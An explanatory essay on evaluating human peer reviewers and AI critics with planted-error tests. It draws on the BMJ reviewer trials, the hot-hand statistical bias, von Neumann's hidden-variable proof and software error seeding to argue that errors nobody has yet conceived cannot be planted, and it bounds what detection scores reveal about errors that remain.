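# Errors that cannot be planted: what known-answer tests of reviewers and AI critics leave out

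## How reviewers are tested with planted errors

In peer review, experts check other experts' work before anyone relies on it. A scientific journal, for instance, sends a submitted paper to researchers in the same field, who report its faults and recommend whether the editor should publish it. AI systems now do some of this checking too. A *critic* is an AI system that looks for errors in work by people or other AI systems.

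Measuring how well a reviewer finds errors is hard because the tester needs to know which errors the work contains. A *known-answer test* gives a reviewer work whose errors the tester already knows. The simplest way to set one up is to use *planted errors*, which the tester adds to the work on purpose to see whether the reviewer finds them. Medical journals were testing human reviewers this way in the 1990s, and researchers now do the same with AI reviewers.

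### Why testers plant errors

A *natural error* is a mistake the author made unintentionally, and a reviewer's job is to catch such errors. Editors need reviewers because in most expert work nobody has a full list of the natural errors.

Only some natural errors are on record. A *recorded error* is one that someone later found and documented, for instance in a correction or a retraction notice. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* is a retrospective review of 127 articles on medical trials, 24 of which had at least one published correction. The corrections listed 38 errors, six of them serious enough to affect a study's conclusions; one article had given a study's length as 158 weeks instead of 216. The record includes only errors that somebody noticed and a journal agreed to correct, so the other 103 articles may be free of errors, or nobody may have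 looked hard enough. Testers do use recorded errors, but a reviewer scored against the record gets no credit for finding a new error in such an article.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, considered two other ways to evaluate reviewers before planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. One was to have AI models judge one another's reviews, but this would not reveal a category of error that every model misses. The other was to use human reviews as the standard, but these vary widely in quality. Planting avoids both problems because the tester knows how many errors were added, so a reviewer that reports three of nine planted errors has missed six.

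### The procedure

A complete test runs as follows:

1. Choose a piece of work believed to be sound.
2. Choose the kinds of error to plant. A *kind of error* is a class of errors that share a cause or form, such as sign errors or unstated exclusions.
3. Insert instances of those kinds into the work.
4. Check that each insertion really is an error.
5. Give the altered work to the reviewer.
6. Match the reviewer's comments to the insertions.
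7. Compute the *detection rate*, which is the share of the errors present that the reviewer reports. For planted errors, this is the number reported divided by the number planted.
8. Give the reviewer an unaltered copy as well, and count the *false positives*: reported errors that are not errors.

One of the largest tests of human reviewers took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed which planted errors the journal's reviewers caught. The data came from a trial of reviewer training described earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). About half of the 1,256 reviewers assessed agreed to take part. The count is 609 in the 2004 article and 607 in the 2008 one.

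The team used three published papers as the sound work in which to plant errors. Each reported a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns participants to different treatments by chance. The papers covered ways of organising clinical work, such as record keeping, so that any medical reviewer would be competent to judge them. The team removed the authors' names and changed the titles and locations. Some reviewers still traced the originals, and either assumed that a published paper must be good or realised that somebody had corrupted it and looked harder.

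Publication is only a modest guarantee that a paper is sound. A published paper may already contain errors before the tester plants any, and a reviewer who finds one of these gets no credit, because the detection rate counts only the planted errors.

The team put fourteen methodological errors into each paper and classed nine as major and five as minor. One of the major errors was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns people to its groups, which can make the groups differ before any treatment begins. Testers usually draw the kinds of error they plant from existing sources. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a study of trainee doctors, the researchers made ten errors per manuscript by breaking published guidelines for reporting research, and they chose the errors to suit a curriculum. Litvak compiled a list of 62 kinds of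 error from existing classifications and checklists. This practice is sensible, but it means that planted errors tend to be of kinds that a profession has already written down.

The tester chooses how hard the planted errors are to find, as well as what kind they are. Litvak's first set was so easy for the AI models that it could not separate good systems from bad ones, and he revised it several times. A detection rate of 70 per cent therefore depends on both the reviewer's ability and how hard the tester chose to make the errors.

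Checking the planted errors matters because a change that isn't really an error corrupts the score. If a tester believes a changed sentence is wrong but it is defensible, a good reviewer passes over it and the tester records a miss. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had an AI model propose each edit to a research paper and accepted the edit only if it passed an automatic check. Litvak spot-checked his planted errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, and he concedes that a few may not be real errors.

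The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid, had three weeks for each paper, and received the journal's standard guidance. They knew that the papers were part of a study, which the team acknowledged could distort the results in either direction. People may try less hard on an artificial task, or harder because someone is watching.

Matching reviewers' comments to the planted errors takes judgement. A reviewer who writes that "the allocation of patients is unclear", for example, may or may not have caught the biased randomisation. Two researchers independently counted the major errors each review caught, without knowing who had written it or what training the reviewer had received. Their counts had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of editors who rated the general quality of the same reviews reached only 0.65. A large part of the method's appeal is that people can agree on whether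 a review mentions a given error far more easily than on whether the review is good. Tests of AI reviewers produce too many comments for people to match by hand, so Zubeldia and colleagues had three AI models vote on the matches and compared the results with a human's verdicts on one paper.

The *BMJ* trial had no unaltered copies, so it could not measure false positives. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a high detection rate but be useless to an editor. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore gave each AI reviewer a clean copy of every paper, with no planted errors, alongside the altered ones. Clean copies could still contain errors of their own, so when a reviewer flagged a problem in one, the judges had to decide whether it was a genuine fault in the original, a false positive or a matter open to argument. The false-positive rate, calculated as a reviewer's false positives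 divided by all the flags it raised on clean copies, was below 10 per cent for most of the systems.

### What the *BMJ* reviewers caught

On the first paper, before any training, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or about 29 per cent. The averages were 2.71 (30 per cent) for the second paper and 3.0 (33 per cent) for the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article that discusses the trial, gives the number of reviewers for each paper as between 418 and 522, and the standard deviation on the first paper as 1.9. Reviewers therefore varied widely, and it was unremarkable to report as few as one major error or as many as four.

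Average scores rose slightly from paper to paper, but the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors on it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). The later averages therefore come from a somewhat stronger group, and the rise does not show that reviewers were improving. Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after training, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for each reviewer's starting score. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later pooled ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

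These averages hide large differences between kinds of error. Reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. Over 60 per cent of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper named it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the rest. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers may well miss the majority of serious faults, particularly those related to a study's context. So a reviewer who finds a respectable number of errors overall may reliably catch biased randomisation but miss nearly all errors of another kind.

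These figures may understate what reviewers can see, because a journal reviewer's job is to advise an editor, and one fatal flaw is enough for that. Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. *The Peer Review Process*, a survey of the subject, describes an earlier experiment, in 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and found that no reviewer spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was unknowingly a reviewer in a *BMJ* test that fits this description. In a pair of letters by Greenhalgh and Wells in *Times Higher Education*, she recalls that she listed three fatal flaws, said there were more, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. Nobody took up the offer, and such a review would score at most three out of eight.

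The objection explains part of the low score but probably not all of it. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did recommend it. The first paper had nine major faults, but 30 per cent of the reviewers who went on to review a second paper did not recommend rejecting it, and neither did 42 per cent of those who dropped out. Still, Greenhalgh's experience illustrates that a detection rate measures what reviewers report under the conditions of the test, which can be less than what they notice.

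Greenhalgh's deeper complaint was that the journal's staff treated review as a technical task of spotting errors, when much of it is interpretation and judgement. She also thought that artificial studies of review carry the assumptions of the people who design them. Reviewers in such a study cannot lose marks for missing an error that its designers never considered.

### Scores for AI critics, and what they leave open

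That complaint has become more pressing now that the reviewer may be an AI system. Litvak argues that AI assistance is increasing the number of papers while human attention stays limited, and he asks how anyone would measure when it is time to hand reviewing over to AI. Anyone responsible for a critic's work, whether a journal editor or a team that uses one AI system to check another, can use a detection rate to compare systems and decide how much human checking to keep. If a critic misses half of the planted citation errors, for example, a person can keep checking citations. The 2026 tests provide such rates. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30.

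Zubeldia and colleagues planted only "objective, localisable" errors, meaning faults that a judge can locate in the text and confirm. They left out missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and questions of interpretation, because these are harder to quantify and mostly lack a clear right answer. Litvak considers his most important limitation to be that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with the natural errors in real papers.

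Two worries follow. The first, the *weak claim*, is that a planted-error score is poor evidence about kinds of error that the tester did not plant. The *BMJ* results make this plausible, since the same reviewers did much better on some planted kinds than on others. If catching biased randomisation is a poor guide to catching faults in a study's context, there is little reason to expect it to be a good guide to errors that were not planted. But the claim can be tested, and it would be much weaker if reviewers who do well on planted errors also turned out to do well on natural errors of other kinds. Where the claim holds, testers can respond by planting more kinds of error.

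The *strong claim* is that no test of this type can cover some errors, however many kinds the tester plants. To plant an error, a tester has to think of it, build an instance of it and recognise the result as an error. The tester cannot plant an *unconceived error*, which is one of a kind that they have no description of when building the test. A mistake in reasoning that no human can follow might also be impossible to plant, even if the tester could describe it in general terms. If the strong claim is right, a critic could report every planted error in every test that anyone knows how to build, and its overseers would still have no measurement of how it handles errors that cannot be planted.

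## What makes an error impossible to plant

The strong claim is about errors that a tester cannot plant, however many other kinds the tester plants. A tester must meet several requirements to plant an error, and which of them are hard to meet depends on the error. Some errors only take a lot of work to plant, while others are impossible to plant.

### Four conditions for planting

A tester can plant an error and score reviewers on it only if the tester can:

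1. conceive the kind of error, which means having some description of it;
2. build an instance of it in a particular piece of work;
3. be sure that the instance is an error;
4. tell whether a review has named it.

A sign error in an equation meets all four conditions. Everybody knows that sign errors happen, changing a sign takes a few seconds, algebra shows whether the result is wrong, and a reviewer who notices will point to the equation. The biased randomisation in the *BMJ* papers also meets them, though matching reviewers' comments to it takes more judgement.

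A flawed framing is much harder to plant. Suppose a trial compares two ways of keeping medical records, measures how long doctors spend writing, and concludes that the faster system is better. The arithmetic may be correct, but the trial measured doctors' time when the hospital needed to know whether patients get the right treatment. This is a *conceptual flaw*, a fault in a work's question, definitions, assumptions or framing that may be present even when the authors carried out every step correctly.

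A fault in a study's framing isn't confined to one passage. If the tester takes a sound study of patients' health and changes only the stated aim, the aim no longer matches the measurements, and that inconsistency is a different error that is easier to spot. To plant the framing fault itself, the tester would have to rewrite the aim, measurements, results and conclusion together, which would produce a new paper that may contain other mistakes. It is also harder to judge whether a reviewer has found the flaw. One reviewer may write that the outcome doesn't matter to patients and another that the conclusion goes too far, and somebody has to decide whether either has identified it. Researchers have still built benchmarks that plant conceptual errors, so the obstacles are the work involved and the reliability of the result.

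An *omission* is the absence of something relevant, and the obvious way to plant one is to delete something. If a trial report explains that sicker patients were more likely to drop out, the tester can cut the explanation and see whether a reviewer asks about it. But the tester can cut only what the authors included, so this method tests reviewers on points that authors usually remember. If the authors never raised a point, a tester who notices the gap can still use the paper, but has found a natural error rather than planted one. A tester who overlooks the same point will think the paper is sound.

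Every paper also leaves out indefinitely many things. A reviewer who lists twenty missing considerations may well include the one that was deleted, and the judges then have to decide how many of the other nineteen are false positives.

Some faults are matters of judgement, such as a sample that may be too small or a simplifying assumption that may be unfair. A tester can easily describe such a fault and write it into a paper, but competent people will disagree about whether it is an error, so it fails the third condition.

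Testers cannot plant a kind of error they have not conceived of. The paper they took to be sound may still contain errors of that kind. If a reviewer reports one, judges who don't recognise it as an error may record a false positive, which lowers the reviewer's score for a correct report.

### Errors the reviewer does not expect

It is tempting to sum all this up by saying that a test covers only the errors people expect. That runs together three different situations:

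- The tester knows about an error that the reviewer does not expect.
- The tester has no description of the error, although somebody could have worked one out from existing knowledge.
- No human could yet describe the error, because the necessary ideas do not exist.

An error can be planted even if the reviewer doesn't expect it. The best-known demonstration comes from radiology and concerns *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something obvious but unexpected while busy with another task. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) in CT scans, which show the body as a stack of X-ray slices. This was familiar work for them, unlike the artificial tasks in most earlier experiments on inattentional blindness.

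*Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, describes a study in which 24 radiologists each read five scans. Each scan had between 100 and 500 images and contained ten nodules on average. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. The gorilla was dark, whereas nodules are bright, and it faded in and out over five images, close to a real nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked directly at it.

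The researchers easily met all four conditions. They thought of the gorilla, drew it into the scan, knew that it did not belong in a lung, and could easily tell whether a radiologist had mentioned it. A tester who asks a reviewer to check a paper's statistics, but plants an error in its definitions, is doing much the same thing. A low score would suggest that the reviewer's attention or instructions were too narrow, but it would not be evidence about errors that the tester cannot describe.

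A gorilla has no medical meaning, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such experiments, found five radiology studies, some of which used clinically important unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass. The review also mentions that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) applied the design to text instead of images, which is closer to a reviewer's work. They asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and compared how often readers caught each.

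A radiologist who has learned about the gorilla will look for oddities in the next scan, so the design gives only one fair measurement per person, 24 in all. With so few measurements, the exact figure of 83 per cent deserves less weight than the finding that most experts can miss something so large.

### The hot hand: an error the testers had not conceived

Basketball players, coaches and fans widely believe in the *hot hand*, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested the belief in 1985 and concluded that it was an illusion. Their study became a standard example of how people see patterns in chance. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed that the study's main measure was biased and that correcting the bias reverses the conclusion.

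The central experiment used 26 players from the men's and women's teams at Cornell University. Each player shot from a distance where they were likely to make about half their shots, and most took 100. For each player, the researchers compared the share of shots made after at least three hits in a row with the share made after at least three misses in a row. They reasoned that without a hot hand the two shares should be equal on average. The players made 49 per cent of their shots after streaks of hits and 45 per cent after streaks of misses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

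That reasoning sounds right, but it is wrong, and three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. Whenever a flip comes up heads, write down the result of the next flip. Then work out what share of the results on the page are heads. The eight possible sequences are equally likely:

| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
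| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two of the sequences give no share to write down. The average share over the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent, while most people expect 1/2.

The coin is fair and its flips are independent. The table contains eight written results, and four of them are heads. The shortfall comes from working out a share for each sequence and then averaging the shares. HHH supplies two heads but has the same weight in the average as THT, which supplies one tail. This imbalance is systematic because a head makes the next flip eligible for recording, so heads tend to appear in sequences with several recorded results, where each result counts for less. A tail makes the next flip ineligible, so it is more often the only recorded result in its sequence.

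Gilovich and his co-authors averaged the same way, with one share per player. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the expected share is below the true probability for any finite sequence of three or more independent trials, as long as a recorded trial can come before the last one. The shortfall generally shrinks as the sequence gets longer and grows as the streak gets longer. With 100 flips of a fair coin, for example, the expected share of heads after a streak of five heads is only 35 per cent.

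By symmetry, the bias raises the share of hits after a run of misses, so it distorts the difference between the two shares even more. A player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand should show a difference of about minus 8 percentage points, but the researchers had compared their players' differences with zero. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure, the average of the individual differences rose from 3 points to 13, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points. Miller and Sanjurjo acknowledge that players may still see a hot hand where there is none, or overestimate a real one.

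A tester in 1990 who wanted to know whether reviewers could find faults in statistical arguments would have had no description of the streak bias, and would probably have taken the 1985 study for a sound paper. If a reviewer had written that the players' results should be compared with minus 8 and not with zero, the judges would very likely have rejected the comment. In informal conversations with researchers and surveys of students, Miller and Sanjurjo found that almost everyone believed the share should equal the underlying probability, often with great conviction.

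Repeating the study did not expose the fault either, because the replications used the same measure. A close replication in 2013, with Olympic-level players taking 40 shots each, found an average difference of minus 2 points. With so few shots the bias is about minus 20 points, so the corrected figure is plus 18. Players and coaches had always rejected the 1985 conclusion. On the corrected figures they were right, but they could not say where the study had gone wrong. A reviewer who wrote only that the result contradicts what coaches see on court would get no credit in a known-answer test, because the reviewer would not have identified an error.

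Whether the bias was unconceived in 1985 depends partly on how broadly one defines a kind of error. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that, for streaks of length one, it is essentially the same as a bias that statisticians had already described in time-series data, in work going back to 1926. It is also a form of selection bias, which a tester might well have had on a list. But a list of such broad categories can look more complete than it is. The category would not have shown a tester how to build this particular error, and planting some other selection bias would have revealed little about whether reviewers could find this one.

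Now that Miller and Sanjurjo have described the bias, a tester can plant it. For example, the tester could take a study that handles streaks correctly, perhaps by shuffling each player's hits and misses many times to see what differences chance produces, and replace that step with a simple comparison against zero. The three-coin table proves that the altered version is wrong, and a reviewer who catches the error will say that the expected difference isn't zero. The error now meets all four conditions.

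That came too late for anybody who relied on the study in the meantime. An AI critic whose training data included the 2018 article may also recognise the error, in which case planting it tests only recall of a known mistake. The more interesting question is whether the critic could have found the mistake before anyone described it, and the test can't answer that.

### Von Neumann's proof: a disputed error

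Experts sometimes disagree about whether an alleged error is one, even after it has been described in detail in print. A well-known case comes from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. For most measurements, the theory gives only the probabilities of the possible results. A *hidden variable* would be a further fact about a particle, missing from the theory, that fixes the result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a proof that nobody could add hidden variables without fundamentally changing the theory.

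The proof is about averages. Take many particles in the same quantum state, measure a quantity R on them, and call the average result Exp(R). Von Neumann assumed that averages add up:

Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

The averages of R and S trivially add up if one can measure both together on the same particle. Quantum mechanics often rules that out, yet the averages still add up for particles in an ordinary quantum state. From this additivity and three other assumptions, von Neumann derived a formula for the averages of any group of particles. The formula implies that in every group some quantity gives varying results. But if particles had hidden variables, one could sort them by those variables into groups in which every measurement has a fixed result. Von Neumann concluded that such groups could not exist within the structure of quantum mechanics.

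The German philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935. Mermin and Schack (2018) explain her criticism in *Homer nodded* and agree with it. The averages add up for a whole group of particles in the same quantum state, but nothing shows that they also add up in the smaller groups that hidden variables would pick out. Hermann wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". The physicist John Bell, who did not know of her work, published a very similar objection in 1966.

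Bell illustrated it with *spin*, a property of particles such as electrons. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1. Let R be the spin along one direction and S the spin along another at right angles to it. Measuring R + S takes a third arrangement of the apparatus, and the result is always +√2 or −√2. Suppose that hidden variables fix all three results in advance. In a group of particles that all have the same fixed results, each average equals the fixed value, so von Neumann's assumption requires the values of R and S to add up to the value of R + S. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, never to √2 or −√2. The averages over the whole group can still add up, and on Bell's view that is all quantum mechanics requires.

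A hidden-variable theory already existed by then. *Hidden Variables* (2024), which defends von Neumann's analysis, recounts that David Bohm published one in 1952, reviving a 1927 idea of Louis de Broglie's. It adds that until then most physicists had accepted the proof as strong support for the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Hermann's criticism had remained largely unknown. Whether an error counts as unconceived therefore depends on what the tester has read. A tester in 1950 might have had no description of the alleged error even though one had been in print for fifteen years.

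By the 1980s Bell was calling the proof "foolish". Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, calls it "valid and sensible". He argues that von Neumann never claimed to rule out every hidden-variable theory, only those that, like quantum mechanics, represent physical quantities by mathematical objects called operators. He also thinks critics have misread the assumption about averages. If nobody can measure R and S together, it isn't clear what "R + S" means. On Dieks's reading, the assumption defines that sum, so it can't be a mistaken claim about the world.

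Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum of R and S, by adding the operators that stand for them. The claim about averages is then substantive, and it can fail for the groups that hidden variables would pick out. This seems a good answer to the point about definitions, but it does less to settle how much von Neumann was claiming. He wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. Dieks reads this as a remark about the theory's structure, while Mermin and Schack think von Neumann concluded more than his argument supports, because he never considered giving up the assumption about averages.

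Nobody in this dispute has found a slip in the mathematics, so a tester who used the proof in a known-answer test would have to take sides. Scoring the assumption as an error would penalise a reviewer who agrees with Dieks, and scoring the proof as sound would make Bell's objection a false positive. Judges comparing a review by Hermann with one by Bell might also disagree on whether both had named the same fault. Mermin and Schack think that Hermann and Bell made the same objection, while Dieks considers their technical objections rather different in detail.

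A tester could avoid the dispute by planting the claim that the proof excludes every possible hidden-variable theory, which Dieks and his opponents all agree is false. But spotting an overstated conclusion is much easier than judging whether an assumption is reasonable, and reviewers who catch the overstatement may have no view on the assumption.

### Errors that no human could yet describe

The streak bias took decades to find, though it required only ordinary probability theory, and anyone in 1985 could have listed eight sequences of coin flips. Other errors may depend on ideas that nobody has yet. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had a similar worry in the nineteenth century. He thought there were probably a thousand more hypotheses, besides the ones scientists compare, that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

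The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gave a historical argument for this worry in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, and he summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Scientists usually accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they have considered. That is a good reason to believe the theory only if they have considered all the serious rivals, and Stanford argues that in the past they repeatedly had not. Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to modern physics. At each stage, he says, the evidence then available also supported the next theory, which scientists had not yet thought of. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too, though he concedes that history offers only fallible evidence for this.

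A tester in 1750 could have planted an omission in a paper that inferred Newton's theory of gravity from the motions of the planets by deleting its discussion of Descartes's rival theory. But the paper would also have omitted general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. No tester in 1750 could have described that omission, even after asking more colleagues or reading more widely. A related problem is that people may be unable to recognise the faults in an argument that no human can follow, even when they have a general description of those faults.

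Many philosophers doubt that failing to consider an unconceived rival is a fault. Philip Kitcher, for instance, replies that critics should first produce the rival, and then scientists can decide how seriously to take it. His reply has some force for testing too. A reviewer in 1750 who wrote that there might be a better theory nobody had thought of would have been right, but a tester could hardly give credit for a comment that applies to every paper.

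Stanford's argument is about theories, but a similar one applies to lists of error kinds. If past reviewers repeatedly accepted work containing kinds of error that nobody had yet described, today's lists are probably incomplete. The hot-hand study fits this pattern, and so does von Neumann's proof if his critics are right. Two cases are too few for an induction like Stanford's, which draws on examples from across the history of science. But the conclusion is modest, since one missing kind that matters is enough to make a list incomplete.

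Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, replies to Stanford. He grants that scientists fail to conceive of many good alternatives, but disputes that this undermines all their present beliefs. He argues that some parts of a theory rest on detailed causal knowledge, the kind that lets people manipulate things systematically, and that those parts are likely to survive when the theory changes. For example, successive physicists in the early twentieth century held very different theories of the electron, but all of them believed that it had negative charge, and experiments that used the charge supported this belief.

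Stanford has two worries about replies of this type. Scientists may be able to identify the lasting parts of a theory only in hindsight, and what survives may be too little to be worth defending. Chakravartty answers that causal knowledge can identify the lasting parts in advance, and that knowing the properties of things nobody can see is a substantial achievement. He admits his account of how this works is only a sketch.

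Chakravartty's reply is a reason to trust the entries already on a list of error kinds. Researchers understand how biased randomisation distorts a trial and can produce the distortion at will, so biased randomisation should remain a real kind of error whatever people discover later. But the reply doesn't show that the list is complete, because Chakravartty starts by granting that people miss things. A philosopher can accept that concession and still defend present scientific knowledge, but it is a bigger problem for someone deciding how far to trust a critic, because that person is worried about exactly the kinds that are missing.

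*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that history gives no evidence of plausible unconceived rival theories in particular domains of science, and that in the long run scientists may come to have evidence that there are none. This suggests asking, one field at a time, whether a list of known errors is complete. A citation can be wrong in only a few ways: the work may not exist, the details may be inaccurate, or the work may not support the claim. A list of citation errors that has gone years without a new entry could well be nearly complete. It is harder to believe that a list of errors in statistical reasoning is nearly complete, since a basic error remained for 33 years in one of the field's best-known studies.

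## What a planted-error score can and cannot tell you about the errors that remain

An incomplete list of error kinds does little harm if the missing kinds are rare or if reviewers catch them anyway. Someone who relies on a critic mostly wants to know how many errors remain after its review. A planted-error score gives part of the answer, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### The total miss rate

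The *miss rate* for a kind of error is the share of those errors that a reviewer fails to report. Let w be the share of all natural errors that belong to a given kind, and m the miss rate for that kind. The total miss rate M is the sum of w times m over all kinds:

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Suppose 80 per cent of natural errors are sign errors and the other 20 per cent are unstated exclusions. If the reviewer misses 5 per cent of the sign errors and 45 per cent of the exclusions, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 13 per cent.

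A planted-error test estimates m, the miss rate for each kind of error, but not w, each kind's share of the errors authors actually make. A tester who plants equal numbers of the two kinds will report a miss rate of 25 per cent. If unstated exclusions made up 80 per cent of natural errors, the same reviewer's true miss rate would be 37 per cent.

The weights can change which of two reviewers looks better. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe a study in which Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and compared 65 people with 11 checking programs. The people found 37 per cent of the errors on average, and the programs 27 per cent. But the programs did better when a number was stored as text, finding 82 per cent of those errors to the people's 15, while the people did better when a formula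 carried out its operations in the wrong order, finding 57 per cent to the programs' 9. A company whose staff often store numbers as text might do better with the programs, despite their lower average.

For kinds that the tester did not plant, the test gives no estimate of m at all. The reviewer might catch all of those errors or none of them. Let u be the share of natural errors that belong to unplanted kinds, and p the miss rate over the planted kinds, weighted by how common each is in real work. Then:

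(1 − u)p ≤ M ≤ (1 − u)p + u

Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors of the planted kinds. If unplanted kinds make up 5 per cent of natural errors, the reviewer's total miss rate is between 9.5 and 14.5 per cent, depending on whether they catch all or none of the unplanted kinds. If unplanted kinds make up 30 per cent, the range is 7 to 37 per cent.

The gap between the two limits is u, so a better score does not narrow it. With u at 30 per cent, a critic that caught every planted error could still miss up to 30 per cent of the natural ones. The upper limit is pessimistic because it is reached only if the reviewer misses every error of an unplanted kind. Evidence that scores on planted kinds also apply to other kinds would lower it. For example, if the tester had good reason to think that the reviewer catches at least half of the errors of unplanted kinds, the upper limit in the 30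 per cent case would fall from 37 to 22 per cent.

A tester can reduce u by planting more kinds of error. According to the strong claim, some of u will always remain, because the tester cannot plant unconceived errors. That remainder could be small, and if it were 1 per cent of natural errors, few people would worry about it unless those errors were especially harmful. But the tester doesn't know u, so the methods below are attempts to estimate it or to do without an estimate.

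### Mills's estimate of the errors left

In 1972 Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed using planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a program contains. One person plants errors in the program and another looks for errors of any sort. Suppose the second person finds 80 of the 100 planted errors, along with 40 natural ones. If people find natural errors as easily as planted ones, those 40 are also 80 per cent of the total. The program therefore had 50 natural errors, and 10 are left. In general, with S planted errors, of which the reviewer finds v, and n natural errors found, the estimated number of natural errors is:

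N = S × n / v

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch has tags. McConnell (1997), writing for software managers, gives an example in which testers find 31 of 50 planted errors and 600 natural ones. The formula gives an estimated total of about 968 natural errors, so about 368 are still unfound. He advises planting errors across everything the program does, and at every level of severity from crashes to cosmetic faults.

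The estimate is reliable only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) recommends planting errors at random for this reason, but random placement cannot make a simple error as subtle as a natural one. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors and 80 per cent of half the natural ones, but only 20 per cent of the other half. If they find 40 natural errors, there were 80 to begin with, and they caught 32 of the 40 easy ones and 8 of the 40 hard ones. That leaves 40 errors, four times the 10 that Mills's formula gives. The reviewers would also have found 80 planted errors and 40 natural ones if there had been only 50 natural errors, all as easy to find as the planted ones, so the tester cannot tell from the results which is true.

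It is less clear how badly the assumption fails in practice. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports an experiment with 17 programs written by different people to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, and the researchers concluded that the two groups were roughly alike in difficulty. But errors of the same type differed widely, and planted errors occasionally corrected natural ones.

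Aurigemma and Panko tested error detection on spreadsheets in which students had unintentionally made 97 errors. Human inspectors found 56 per cent of them, close to the rate people achieve with planted errors. Checking software did far worse. In an earlier study with 17 planted errors, four programs had scored between 27 and 84 per cent. On the natural errors, five students each ran two programs and judged whether each program had usefully flagged each error. Of the 970 judgements, five were positive, or about half of one per cent.

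These were mostly different programs from the earlier ones, and the study did not test their mapping features, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the kinds of error seem to explain much of the gap. Aurigemma and Panko classed 84 per cent of the natural errors as planning errors, in which the author had the wrong formula in mind before typing anything, and such a formula may look normal. The earlier testers had mostly planted errors that checking programs were designed to find. Their scores were therefore a fair guide to how well people find natural errors but a very misleading one for software. Testers who have shown that scores carry over to natural errors for human reviewers still need to show this separately for AI critics.

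In 2008, two years before that study, Powell, Baker and Lawson reported a much better result for software on 50 spreadsheets that businesses were using. Automated tools accounted for about 80 per cent of the errors found, and people who read the remaining formulas found most of the rest. But Aurigemma and Panko point out that the inspectors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and did not discuss its purpose with its author, so they may have overlooked many planning errors. If so, the software's share of all the errors would be lower.

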